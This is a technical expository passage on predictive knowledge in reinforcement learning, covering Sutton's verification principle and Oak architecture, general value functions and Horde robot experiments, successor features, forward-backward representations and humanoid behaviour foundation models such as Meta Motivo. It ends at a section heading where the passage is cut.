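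Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, object that even an accurate prediction may not be knowledge. Philosophers commonly require a belief to be justified as well as true to count as knowledge, which excludes lucky guesses. A predictor that outputs random numbers can be exactly right at one time step. A longer record would reveal its errors, but the world does not determine which situations the record has to cover.

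They illustrate the problem with data from a person operating a robotic arm. Two predictors, which differed only in how they represented their inputs, learned to estimate the discounted sum of the elbow joint's future angles over about 2.5 seconds. One predictor's output rose and fell before the angle did, while the other's just followed the current angle. Yet the second predictor had the smaller error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial.

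The best reply is that the average error was the wrong check. One could instead measure whether a prediction changes before its signal does, or whether a controller that uses the prediction performs better. Both checks rely only on experience, so justification would just be more verification. But people had to look at a graph to see that the follower was not predicting, and the principle requires the agent to notice this by itself. Kearney and Pilarski suggest that signals internal to the learning process might help. They also stress that an accurate prediction need not be useful. In the corridor, an agent could predict the lamp perfectly, and check its prediction at every step, without earning any more reward.

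The last objection is that every test relies on other beliefs. If an agent tries to sit on something and falls, it may have misidentified a chair, lost its balance or misread a sensor. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. One reply is that the agent can eventually find the fault by comparing many tests, since it uses its chair recognizer in many attempts to sit and its balance in many other activities. TD-Gammon succeeded although it corrected most of its estimates against other estimates that might also have been wrong. But each game of backgammon ends with a clear result that helps correct the estimates, and much of life has no such result.

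### Do language models have a ground truth?

In the September 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel suggested that large language models support the idea that knowledge is prediction, since they learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in text. Sutton disagreed. He said that these models predict what a person would say, not what will happen. He argued that they have no goal that would make one reply better than another, so they have no ground truth, and that an unexpected response from a user does not change them. Patel answered that predicting the next token and updating on the surprise is exactly what training does. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, which is an action, not the world's response to one.

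Sutton's reply does not deal with training, in which each prediction is checked against the text and the model is adjusted. When the text contains conversations, the model also practices predicting the other speaker's answer. By Sutton's 2001 standard, this is verified knowledge, but it is knowledge of text. If people often repeat a mistake, a model that predicts the mistake is correct about the text.

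Sutton's objection is stronger for models in use, since the weights of most do not change in response to what users say. On the 2026 podcast, he said that people make sure a language model is correct and then freeze it, which is the human maintenance he had criticized in 2001. Khurram Javed, his former student, accepted as a partial exception that the coding company Cursor updates some of its models on data pooled from many users, though Javed considers this an inefficient way to teach a model what one user wants.

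Patel also mentioned models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that these can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is closer to planning, because one can compute the consequences of a step, whereas those of actions in the physical world have to be learned. His answer is consistent with his principle, but it does not cover a model trained by running programs and receiving the results, which are consequences of its own actions. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* reports that in June 2026 he went further, arguing that generative AI cannot evaluate its own outputs and so is incapable of real discovery. That seems too sweeping for mathematics, where a proof checker can evaluate them.

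### Oak

Sutton supports world models. He told Patel that an agent needs a policy, a value function, a perception component that constructs its state, and a transition model, his term for a world model. He thinks the agent should learn the transition model from everything it senses, with reward as a small but crucial part. His design for such an agent is the Oak architecture. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) page *The OaK Architecture* (2025) contains the abstract of his talk on the design, which includes the sentence "We need world models and planning." NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a later talk, repeats the sentence.

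Oak is meant to create its own abstractions in five steps, which the corridor can illustrate. The agent constructs a feature, such as one that is active when it observes "loading". It sets itself the subtask of making that feature active. It learns an option, a policy with a rule for when to stop, that solves the subtask by walking left until "loading" appears. It then learns a model of the option, which predicts where the walk will end and how much reward the agent will collect on the way. Finally, it plans with that model. With a second option for reaching the right end, the agent can plan the eight-step round trip as two decisions.

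Each time the agent follows an option to its end, it can compare the result with the model's prediction. The agent could verify knowledge such as the route to the lunchroom on its own in this way. However, the model predicts the agent's next state, which the agent computes itself, so the check is only as good as that state. If the state omitted the load flag, the same walk would sometimes earn a reward and sometimes not, and the agent could not tell in advance which would happen.

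Every part of Oak keeps learning. Each weight has its own step size, which controls how far the weight moves after an error, and the agent learns the step sizes too. On the podcast, Sutton explained that most weights should have tiny step sizes so that a new example does not destroy old knowledge. Learned step sizes also help determine which belief to correct after a failed test.

The principle does affect who should build the model. On the same podcast, Javed accepted that agents should learn from simulators but said they should build the simulators themselves, because an agent can correct a model it learned from experience, whereas a hand-built one stays wrong until a person notices. Sutton claimed that nobody in the field had learned a model and then planned with it, though he allowed there might be a counterexample. There are several, including MuZero and the simulated robot that planned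 with a learned PSR. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it discovered itself, is easier to defend.

Oak is still a plan. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* reports that Sutton considers it out of reach until there are algorithms that can learn continually. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that he and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. According to the Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture*, the lab is in Toronto and its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. Javed said on the podcast that this is impossible with current technology, since just storing that many parameters would probably take more than 20 watts.

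The lab's first research post addresses a narrower problem, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. A standard training method adjusts all of a network's parameters after every error, even when the error is only noise. The lab's algorithm, NetworkIDBD, learns to give credit only to signals that predict something, and in the lab's own tests it found the real pattern where the standard method did not. A self-verifying agent would need an ability like this to distinguish a false belief from an unlucky outcome.

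## General value functions and the Horde architecture

A general value function (GVF) is a prediction that an agent can learn and check from its own experience, as Sutton's verification principle requires. It has the same mathematical form as an ordinary value function but replaces reward with any signal the designer chooses. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil et al., 2011) introduced GVFs and an architecture that learns many of them at once.

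### A value function for any signal

A GVF has three parts. The policy $\pi$ specifies how the agent would behave. The cumulant $c$ is the signal to add up. The continuation function $\gamma$ determines how far ahead the sum extends: the sum carries on in full where $\gamma$ is 1 and stops where it is 0, and values in between give later signals less weight. The GVF is the expected sum:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,c_t + \gamma_{t+1}\, c_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1}\gamma_{t+2}\, c_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s\,\big]$$

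Here $c_t$ is the cumulant for the step taken at time $t$, and $\gamma_{t+1}$ is the value of the continuation function after that step. If the cumulant is reward and $\gamma$ is constant, this is the ordinary value function. Horde's version has a fourth part, a value added once when the sum ends, but a designer can include it in the cumulant.

Ending the sum does not interrupt anything in the world. In an example from Sutton and colleagues, a racer's spouse may care less about when the race ends than about when the racer comes home for dinner. Predictions of both times are well defined and concern the same events. Together, the three parts define a question with a correct numerical answer, and the agent's estimate is accurate to the extent that it matches this answer.

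### Three questions about the corridor

| Question | Policy | Cumulant | The sum ends when | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many steps until the lamp comes on? | any | 1 per step | the lamp is on | 1 if the lamp is off now, 2 if it is on |
| How many steps until "unloading" appears if the agent keeps moving right? | always right | 1 per step | the agent observes "unloading" | 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 from cells 0 to 4 |
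| How much reward follows if the agent keeps moving right, up to its first step from the unloading end? | always right | reward | the agent takes a step from cell 4 | in cells 1 to 4, 1 with a load and 0 without |

In cell 0, the answer to the reward question is 1 if the agent is carrying a load and 2 if it isn't, because an agent without a load gets a reward for picking one up and another for delivering it.

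The reward question has to end on a particular step rather than on an observation. The reward for a delivery comes one step after the agent reaches cell 4, so a sum that stopped on arrival would miss it. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2017) handles such cases by letting $\gamma$ depend on the state before the step, the action and the state after it. In the paper's simulated taxi task, the sum should end when the taxi picks up its passenger. When it ended every time the taxi arrived at the pickup point with the passenger aboard, the learned policy kept driving back to that point and never delivered the passenger. The taxi did deliver the passenger when the sum ended only at the pickup action.

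A GVF's cumulant must be a signal the agent receives or computes, so the load flag cannot be a cumulant. But the reward question expresses the earlier restatement of "I have a load" as a GVF, and in cells 1 to 4 its answer equals the flag. GVFs about observations alone, like a PSR's tests, would have the same answers whether or not the agent had a load.

The agent computes its estimate from its own state, so even a well-defined question can get a poor answer. For the lamp question, the current observation is enough. The question about "unloading" requires a state that distinguishes the three cells where the agent sees "travel", and the predictive state of a PSR does that. For the reward question, the state must also contain the load flag.

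### Learning from one step at a time

An agent could learn a GVF by following the policy until the sum ends and comparing the total with its prediction. Temporal-difference learning doesn't need to wait that long. After every step, the agent computes the error

$$\delta_t = c_t + \gamma_{t+1}\,\hat v(z_{t+1}) - \hat v(z_t)$$

and moves its estimate $\hat v(z_t)$ a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the agent has already learned that "unloading" is one step away from cell 3. A single step right from cell 2 to cell 3 then gives a target of $1 + 1 = 2$ for cell 2, although the agent has not gone on to the end.

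This matters most in off-policy learning, where the agent behaves differently from the policy in the question. An agent that moves at random walks straight from cell 0 to cell 4 in only one of 16 attempts on average, but with temporal-difference learning it can learn about always moving right from every step right it takes. The learner weights each step by the ratio $\rho = \pi(a)/b(a)$, where $b$ is the policy the agent is following. For random moves, $\rho$ is 2 for a step right and 0 for a step left. A learner for always moving left can use the remaining steps, and learners for other policies can use whichever steps are consistent with those policies. The agent can therefore learn about many policies at the same time from the same experience.

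Off-policy learning can make the estimates of ordinary temporal-difference methods grow without limit when the agent computes them from shared features instead of storing a separate value for every state. Horde therefore uses a gradient temporal-difference method, which corrects the updates with a second set of weights. Its computation per step grows in proportion to the number of features, so it is fast enough for a robot.

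The method cannot make up for a state that lacks necessary information. Suppose the agent moves at random and its state records the cell but not the load. In cell 1 it has a load three-quarters of the time, so an agent that compared its predictions with complete outcomes would learn an answer of 0.75 to the reward question. One-step temporal-difference learning would learn 0.125, because in cell 4 the agent has a load only one time in eight, partly because it often bumps into the wall after a delivery, and the updates pass this value back unchanged through cells 3, 2 and 1. Both answers are always wrong, because the correct answer at any moment is either 0 or 1. Only a state that includes the load flag would fix this.

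### Thousands of predictions on a robot

Sutton and colleagues tested Horde on the Critterbot, a wheeled robot. In the simplest test, the robot repeatedly drove toward a wall while one of Horde's learners, called demons, predicted how many steps of about 30 milliseconds remained before a proximity sensor passed a threshold. The demon's predictions were close to the actual counts. Another demon predicted how long a wheel would take to stop, and adjusted its predictions when the wheel went from carpet to air to wood.

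Demons can also learn policies. The robot spun at random for 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second each, while eight demons each learned to maximize a different sensor reading. Sutton and colleagues periodically paused the learning and let each demon control the robot. All eight learned to perform nearly optimally. A single demon needed about 25,000 steps when the robot followed that demon's own policy, so learning all eight policies from random behaviour took only four times as long.

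The Horde experiments show that off-policy learning works on a physical robot, but not that it works at scale. Sutton and colleagues ran thousands of demons in real time on laptops, but their accuracy results come from experiments with at most eight demons. Three of the researchers later acknowledged that each experiment had needed its own features and settings.

*Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011) tested a much larger number of predictions. Psychologists use "nexting" for the continual short-range predictions that people make, such as expecting the next note of a melody. The Critterbot learned 2,160 predictions, each over one of four timescales from 0.1 to 8 seconds, while following the walls of a two-metre pen. Of these, 212 concerned the robot's 53 sensors. The rest concerned components of its own feature vector, which makes them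 an early relative of successor features. A laptop updated all the predictions ten times a second, using 55 of the 100 milliseconds available per step.

Modayil and colleagues recorded 3 hours and 20 minutes of data and afterwards computed the weights that minimized the error for the same features. For a light sensor whose reading rose as the robot passed a lamp, the predictions learned during the run came close to this optimum by the end. Most of the improvement across the predictions came in the first 30 minutes. Even the optimal weights left some error because the features contained only current sensor readings and no history. A learner whose only feature was a constant did much worse.

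The robot in that experiment learned only about the policy it was following. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2018; first published in 2012) tested larger numbers of off-policy predictions. Its 795 questions covered every combination of 53 sensors, three timescales and five policies that each repeat a single action, such as driving forward. The robot moved mostly at random for 7.3 hours, and each step updated the 159 predictions for the policy that matched the robot's action.

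About every five seconds, the researchers interrupted the random behaviour and had the robot follow one of the five policies for five seconds to compare the predictions with what happened. They divided the squared error by the variance of the outcomes, so always predicting the average outcome would score 1. The average score over all 795 questions ended below 1, which shows that the robot had learned something, though a score of 1 is not a demanding standard to beat. No prediction diverged with the final settings, although some had diverged in earlier runs with more aggressive settings.

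These checks took up half of the robot's time, and each one covered only one policy. White and colleagues therefore estimated the error while the robot kept following its random behaviour. Their measure, the projected Bellman error, compares each prediction with its one-step target and counts only the part of the difference that the features can express. On the original questions, it changed over time much as the errors from the test runs did. They then used it to monitor 1,000 predictions about 1,000 randomly generated policies. A desktop computer updated the predictions in 85 milliseconds per step, and the estimated errors fell during learning.

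However, a prediction can have a low projected Bellman error and still be inaccurate. In the corridor, the prediction of 0.125 has a projected Bellman error of zero because, given a state that omits the load, it is fully consistent with the next prediction. An agent that relied on this measure would detect no error to correct.

### Predictions about predictions

The cumulant of a GVF can be the output of another GVF. For example, one demon could learn the probability that the robot will bump into something within a few seconds, and this prediction could define what it means to be near an obstacle. A second demon could then use the first demon's output to predict whether the robot will be near an obstacle when it reaches the end of a wall.

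The idea came from *Temporal-Difference Networks* (Sutton and Tanner, 2015), first presented in 2005. In the simplest temporal-difference network, one prediction estimates the next observation, another estimates what the first prediction will be one step later, and so on, so a chain of 25 predictions extends 25 steps ahead. The links between predictions form the question network, and a separate answer network computes the estimates.

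Sutton and Tanner tested these networks on a row of seven cells, similar to the corridor, in which a special bit is 1 only at the two ends. They compared a network that predicted the bit for every sequence of up to four actions with a method that learned only from complete sequences. After 100 steps of data, the network got 4.5 percent of its predictions wrong, while the other method got 30.8 percent wrong. The network needed only one example of each action in each cell, and could then compute predictions for longer sequences from those for shorter ones.

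In another experiment, the agent could see only the special bit, so it could not tell the middle cells apart. Sutton and Tanner fed each step's predictions back into the network as input for the next step, and the errors approached zero within 250,000 steps. The network had learned a predictive state representation without counting how often tests succeeded, using its own predictions as memory. But the method did not solve every problem they tried, and some seemed to need a longer record of past actions and observations.

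### Accurate predictions that are useless

A prediction built on an earlier one can fail because of a fault that does not show up in the earlier prediction's error. Data from a robotic arm had already shown that a prediction that only follows a signal can have a smaller error than one that anticipates it. *What's a good prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, 2020) tested what happens when other predictions depend on one that only follows its signal.

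Their agent moved around a walled pen in Minecraft. It received 100 pixels sampled from its view and a signal for whether it was touching something. One GVF predicted whether the agent would touch something if it reached out. Two more used this prediction as their cumulant to estimate whether there would be something to touch if the agent turned left or right.

The touch prediction had two versions that estimated the same value. One predicted from the pixels, while the other had a single constant feature, so it could store only one number. This number rose while the agent was touching a wall and fell afterwards, so the prediction only repeated what the agent could already feel. Yet over 250,000 steps, the constant-feature version accumulated less error, as measured by an estimate of the projected Bellman error.

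The constant version made the predictions that relied on it worse. The "turn right" prediction indicated a wall on the right before the agent's turn had put one there, and the "turn left" prediction indicated a wall on the left even as the agent turned away from it. Yet their errors were only slightly higher than those of the versions based on pixels. Kearney and colleagues could see the difference clearly because, unlike the agent, they knew the true layout of the pen.

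They proposed looking at the learning process instead. Their algorithm learns a step size for each weight, as Oak would, and the step size shrinks as the weight settles. They score each feature by dividing the magnitude of its weight by the step size, so a feature with a large, stable weight scores high. This score separated the useful predictions from the useless ones at both levels, whereas the step sizes alone did not separate the two touch predictions. This evidence is promising, but it comes from one simple environment and a predictor they chose because it was bound to fail. The score also measures only how well the features fit the question, so it can't show whether the question is worth asking.

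### Finding the questions

Every combination of policy, cumulant and continuation function defines a GVF, so an agent cannot learn them all. In the experiments above, people chose the questions or generated them at random. Many deep reinforcement-learning agents use such predictions as auxiliary tasks, extra training targets that help a network learn better features. *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (2021) shows that question networks can express several common auxiliary tasks, including predicting the next reward, value over several horizons and when an episode will end.

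Meta-learning can find useful questions automatically. In a method that Veeriah and colleagues published in 2019, one network generates the cumulants and discounts, and a second network learns the answers alongside the main task. The method then adjusts the first network according to how well the second performs on the main task after this training, so it favours questions whose answers help the agent learn to earn reward.

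*Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels* (Nath, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2023) kept the two networks but tied the questions to objects. The system divides each image into parts that tend to correspond to objects and learns one cumulant for each part. The agent uses the predictions as inputs when it chooses actions. Nath and colleagues report that this can outperform earlier ways of discovering GVFs in both fixed and changing tasks. A learned cumulant has no name, but it is still a definite signal, so the agent can check its prediction of the sum.

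Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) removed this constraint in a *Nature* paper. Their agents output a policy and several predictions whose meanings are not fixed in advance. A separate neural network, the meta-network, replaces the usual hand-written learning rule and determines how each agent should change its policy and predictions. The meta-network starts as a random rule, and the researchers adjust it to improve the performance of many agents training in different environments. An earlier version of this approach, in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), had already found its own alternative to value functions.

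The researchers trained one rule on 57 Atari games, then used it unchanged to train agents in two other sets of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They report that the discovered rules outperformed or matched the best existing methods on several challenging benchmarks. They also found that the predictions had come to contain information about upcoming events, such as large rewards, and about how uncertain the agent's policy would be.

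Agents that use such predictions may perform better than agents whose designer chose the questions. But no cumulant or continuation function defines what the predictions should equal, so an agent cannot check them against a signal and can only test whether using them earns more reward.

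## Successor representations and successor features

An agent that has learned a general value function for one reward has to learn another if the reward changes, even if the world works as before. The successor representation avoids this by predicting which states the agent will visit and only then using the reward to compute values. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) proposed it and argued that an agent should treat two states as similar if they lead to similar futures. Two places on opposite sides of a long wall, for example, are not similar in this sense, though they may be close together on a map.

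### Occupancy times reward

Suppose the agent observes the world state, follows a fixed policy and gets reward $r(s)$ for a step taken in state $s$. Let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. The expected reward is $r$ now, $Pr$ one step later and $P^2r$ two steps later, so the values of all states are

$$V = r + \gamma P r + \gamma^2 P^2 r + \dots = (I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots)\, r = M r, \qquad M = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}.$$

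Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The series equals the inverse because multiplying it by $I - \gamma P$ cancels every term except $I$. The matrix $M$ is the successor representation. Its entry $M(s,s')$ is the expected number of future visits to $s'$ for an agent that starts in $s$, with later visits counting for less.

Consider a chain of three states in which A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads back to itself forever. With $\gamma = \tfrac12$,

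$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row describes an agent in A. It is in A now, which counts 1, and in B one step later, which counts ½. It spends all later steps in C, and these count ¼ + ⅛ + … = ½.

If C gives a reward of 1 per step and the other states give nothing, then $r = (0,0,1)$ and $V = Mr = (\tfrac12, 1, 2)$. If the rewards change so that C gives nothing and B gives 4, the same $M$ gives $V = (2, 4, 0)$. The agent has to learn the new rewards, but it doesn't have to walk the chain again.

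A change in the world is different. Put the reward back in C, and let B lead back to A. An agent in A or B can now never reach C, so the correct values are $(0, 0, 2)$, but the stored $M$ still gives $(\tfrac12, 1, 2)$. The correct matrix is

$$M' = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac43 & \tfrac23 & 0 \\ \tfrac23 & \tfrac43 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

One changed transition made two rows of $M$ wrong, because each row includes the effects of every later transition. An agent that stored $P$ could replace one row of $P$ and recompute $M$. An agent that learns $M$ by temporal-difference learning adjusts only the row of the state it has just left. When it observes B lead to A, it starts to correct the row for B, but the row for A doesn't change until the agent next leaves A.

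*Predictive representations* (2024), a review of these methods, describes them as trading flexibility for efficiency. The agent stores answers in advance, so it can look them up with little computation, but it can answer only certain questions. For example, $M$ adds up visits over all future steps, so an agent that has only $M$ generally cannot tell when it will visit a state.

People seem to make a similar trade. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, taught participants sequences of states that led to different rewards. They then changed either the rewards or the transitions late in the sequences, without letting participants revisit the starting states, and asked which starting state was better. An agent that recomputed values from $P$ would adapt equally well to both changes. Participants revised their preferences more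 readily when the rewards changed, as they would if they had stored something like $M$. They still adjusted somewhat when the transitions changed, so they probably did not rely on stored occupancies alone. According to *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, researchers have often assumed that people learn such a representation through one-step temporal-difference learning.

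### Features in place of states

A table with a row and a column for every state is out of the question for a robot with a camera. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with a short list of features. They assume that the reward for a step is a weighted sum of the features of that step,

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w,$$

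where $\phi$ is the vector of features and $w$ the vector of weights. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the expected discounted sums of these features, and the action value follows from them:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi_t + \gamma \phi_{t+1} + \gamma^2 \phi_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s, a_t = a\big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w.$$

Each component of $\psi^\pi$ is a general value function whose cumulant is one feature, so the agent can learn and check it in the same way. With one feature for every possible transition, $\psi^\pi$ is the successor representation extended from states to transitions.

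Successor features separate the consequences of acting, represented by $\psi^\pi$, from the agent's goals, represented by $w$. Barreto and colleagues compare $w$ to an animal's appetites, which change with hunger and thirst while the locations of food and water stay the same.

In the corridor, let one feature be 1 on a step that picks up a load and another be 1 on a step that delivers one. The published task has the weights $(1,1)$. An agent that starts in cell 0 without a load and always moves right picks up a load on its first step and delivers it four steps later, so $\psi = (1, 0.95^4) \approx (1, 0.81)$ and the value is about 1.81. The agent can use the same $\psi$ to compute the value under other rewards, which is about 0.81 if only deliveries are rewarded and about 1.44 if the reward is $-1$ for each pickup and 3 for each delivery.

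### Combining stored policies

These numbers are the values of always moving right, which is a poor policy in the corridor. A new reward usually calls for new behaviour as well as new values. Barreto and colleagues get it from policies the agent already has. The agent stores the successor features of several policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, and when a new $w$ arrives it computes the value of each policy under it. In every state it then takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

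$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i \tilde Q^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

They call this step generalized policy improvement. If every estimate $\tilde Q^{\pi_i}$ is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, then in every state

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With exact estimates, the combined policy is at least as good as the best stored policy in each state. Estimation errors weaken this guarantee more when the agent looks further ahead. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the guarantee weakens by $40\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the maximum error in the action-value estimates.

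The combined policy can be much better than any of the policies it combines. Suppose the agent in the corridor has stored only "always left" and "always right" and knows whether it has a load. Neither policy ever earns more than two rewards. With a load in cell 1, "always right" has value $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$ and "always left" has value 0, so the agent goes right. After the delivery, only "always left" leads to another reward, so the agent turns around. The combined policy is therefore optimal.

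A second theorem measures the distance from the optimum. Suppose the stored policies are optimal for tasks with weights $w_j$, and the new task has weights $w_i$. Then the combined policy loses at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\Big)$$

compared with the best policy for the new task, where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of a feature vector. An agent that has solved a task with similar weights will therefore do well. The bound can be very loose. An agent that has solved the published corridor task already behaves optimally if only deliveries pay, but the bound allows it a loss of 40, far more than any policy in the corridor can earn.

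The agent needs suitable policies to start from. If it has only "always left" and "always right" and only deliveries are rewarded, then in cell 4 without a load both actions have zero value under both policies, because neither policy would fetch a load and then deliver it. The agent therefore has no reason to leave the wall, even though it can represent the reward exactly and its predictions have no errors.

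### How well the transfer works

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on a sequence of 250 navigation tasks in a simulated space with four rooms. The agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room and could pick up three kinds of objects on the way. Each task lasted 20,000 steps and gave each kind of object a new random reward between −1 and 1. The agent with successor features earned an average return more than twice that of an agent that reused old policies by an earlier method, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning.

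Some versions of the agent learned their features from rewards collected with Q-learning on the first 20 tasks. They reached good performance faster than an agent whose features predicted the rewards perfectly. Barreto and colleagues suggest this was because the learned features were active almost everywhere, which gave the learner a denser signal.

In another experiment, a simulated two-joint arm had to reach one of 12 target positions. The agent trained on four of them and also improved on the other eight. However, the designers had used the distances to all 12 targets as its features, so the features already covered the eight test tasks.

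Choosing features remains the difficult part. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), suggests using the rewards of actual tasks as the features. The agent then needs no separate feature list, but it represents each new task as a mixture of old ones.

### One representation for every reward

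Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, wanted an agent that could explore without any reward and then, given any reward at all, act well immediately. They went back to occupancies. For a policy $\pi$, let $M^\pi(s,a,s',a')$ be the expected discounted number of times the agent will take action $a'$ in state $s'$ if it starts with action $a$ in state $s$. This table is too large to store, so they compress it into two learned functions, each of which outputs a vector of $d$ numbers. The forward function $F$ describes where an action leads, and the backward function $B$ describes how to get to a place. A third vector $z$, also of $d$ numbers, selects one policy from a continuous family. The functions have to satisfy two conditions for every $z$:

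$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z, \qquad M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a') = F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')\,\rho(s',a').$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of states and actions in the training data. When someone specifies a reward $r$, the agent computes the average of $r$ times $B$ over that data,

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[r(s,a)\,B(s,a)\big],$$

and follows $\pi_{z_r}$ without planning or further training.

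Summing the rewards weighted by the occupancies gives the action values of $\pi_{z_r}$, which equal $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$ by the second condition. By the first condition, $\pi_{z_r}$ takes the action that maximizes this quantity. The policy is therefore greedy with respect to its own action values, so those values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation and the policy is optimal. If the compression is off by $\epsilon$ on average, the policy falls short of the optimal value by at most $3\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest reward.

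The agent trains the functions by repeatedly drawing a random $z$ and applying temporal-difference learning to transitions it has seen. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this only "pseudo reward-free", because each $z$ stands for a task and training requires tasks to sample.

Touati and Ollivier tested the method in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman. With a large enough $d$, its agent reached arbitrary goals about as reliably as agents trained specifically to reach goals. It could also perform tasks they could not. To reach one place while avoiding another, the agent subtracts a multiple of the second place's $B$ vector from the first's. To reach the nearer of two places, it adds the two vectors.

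Compression limits what the agent can distinguish. With $d = 25$ in a maze, the agent often stopped next to its goal, because so few dimensions can represent the general layout but not single cells. In Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier trained $B$ only on the player's position, so the agent could handle only rewards that were functions of position. More generally, they write, "Any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0."

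In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. That is 20 in the corridor, 40 with the lamp, and infinitely many for a robot with continuous joint angles. With fewer dimensions, the predicted optimal values can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. This is compatible with the earlier guarantee because that bound grows with the size of the reward and the compression error.

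They also found that the training target changes as $F$ is learned, because $F$ and $B$ describe policies that depend on $F$. The usual proof that Bellman updates converge therefore does not apply, and whether the algorithm converges is an open question. In a test environment with only three states and three actions, it still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps.

One-step FB learns occupancies only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once for each new reward. In the three-state world its errors fell below 10⁻⁶, though its learning target was easier. It scored higher than the original method on eight of ten sets of simulated control tasks, but five of these gains were small compared with the variation between runs. The largest gain was on a four-legged walker, where the score rose from 246 to 645. One round of improvement may not be enough for tasks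 whose best policy is very different from the behaviour in the data.

### Behaviour foundation models

The main use of forward-backward representations so far is controlling humanoid bodies. Researchers call the resulting systems behavioural foundation models, by analogy with language models that people can prompt for many tasks after a single training run. Systems with this label vary in how they work. *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2025), for instance, uses a form of distillation, training one policy to imitate others.

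Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, built Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body with 69 action dimensions. Because the body is so unstable, random exploration rarely produces anything useful, and forward-backward training on its own tends to collapse to a few bad policies. They therefore added a penalty for moving unlike people. A second network learns to distinguish the model's movements from about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings, and the model learns to move in ways that are hard to distinguish from them.

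A user can prompt the model with a reward, a pose to reach or a movement to copy, each of which becomes a vector $z$. For a pose, $z$ is the pose's $B$ vector, and for a movement, it is the average of the $B$ vectors along the movement. Tirinzoni and colleagues compared the model with specialists trained separately on each task.

| Prompt | Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters | Best specialist |
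|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (average return, 45 rewards) | 152 | 180 | 250 |
| Pose (success rate, 50 poses) | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| Unseen movement (success rate) | 83% | 84% | 94% |

The smaller model averaged 73.4 percent of the specialists' performance, and 61 percent on rewards. A planner with access to the true simulator earned about 18 percent more reward than the smaller model. However, the planner needed at least 30 minutes for a ten-second episode, while the model needed 12 seconds in total.

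Fifty human judges watched the smaller model and the reward specialist attempt the same tasks. They judged that the two succeeded at the reward tasks about equally often, but that the model moved more like a human in 83 percent of them and the specialist in only 4 percent. A reward for moving forward does not specify how to move. The specialist used whatever movements earned reward, while the model moved in ways it had learned from the recordings. So $z$ encodes only some of the agent's preferences, and the rest are built into the policies that $z$ selects from.

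Meta Motivo does poorly on movements that are rare in the recordings, especially those on the ground, and it sometimes falls or stands up unnaturally. It also cannot navigate or handle objects. Its state contains only the positions and velocities of its own body, so it can pursue only rewards for how it moves, and no prompt can specify a task such as picking up a cup.

*BFM-Zero* (2025) applied the approach to a physical robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid. Its training randomizes the simulator's physics and gives the policy a history of observations, so that the policy still works when the real robot behaves differently from the simulated one. The same model copies movements, reaches poses and follows rewards on the real robot, and adapts to new conditions after a little optimization.

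### Wanting what the features can express

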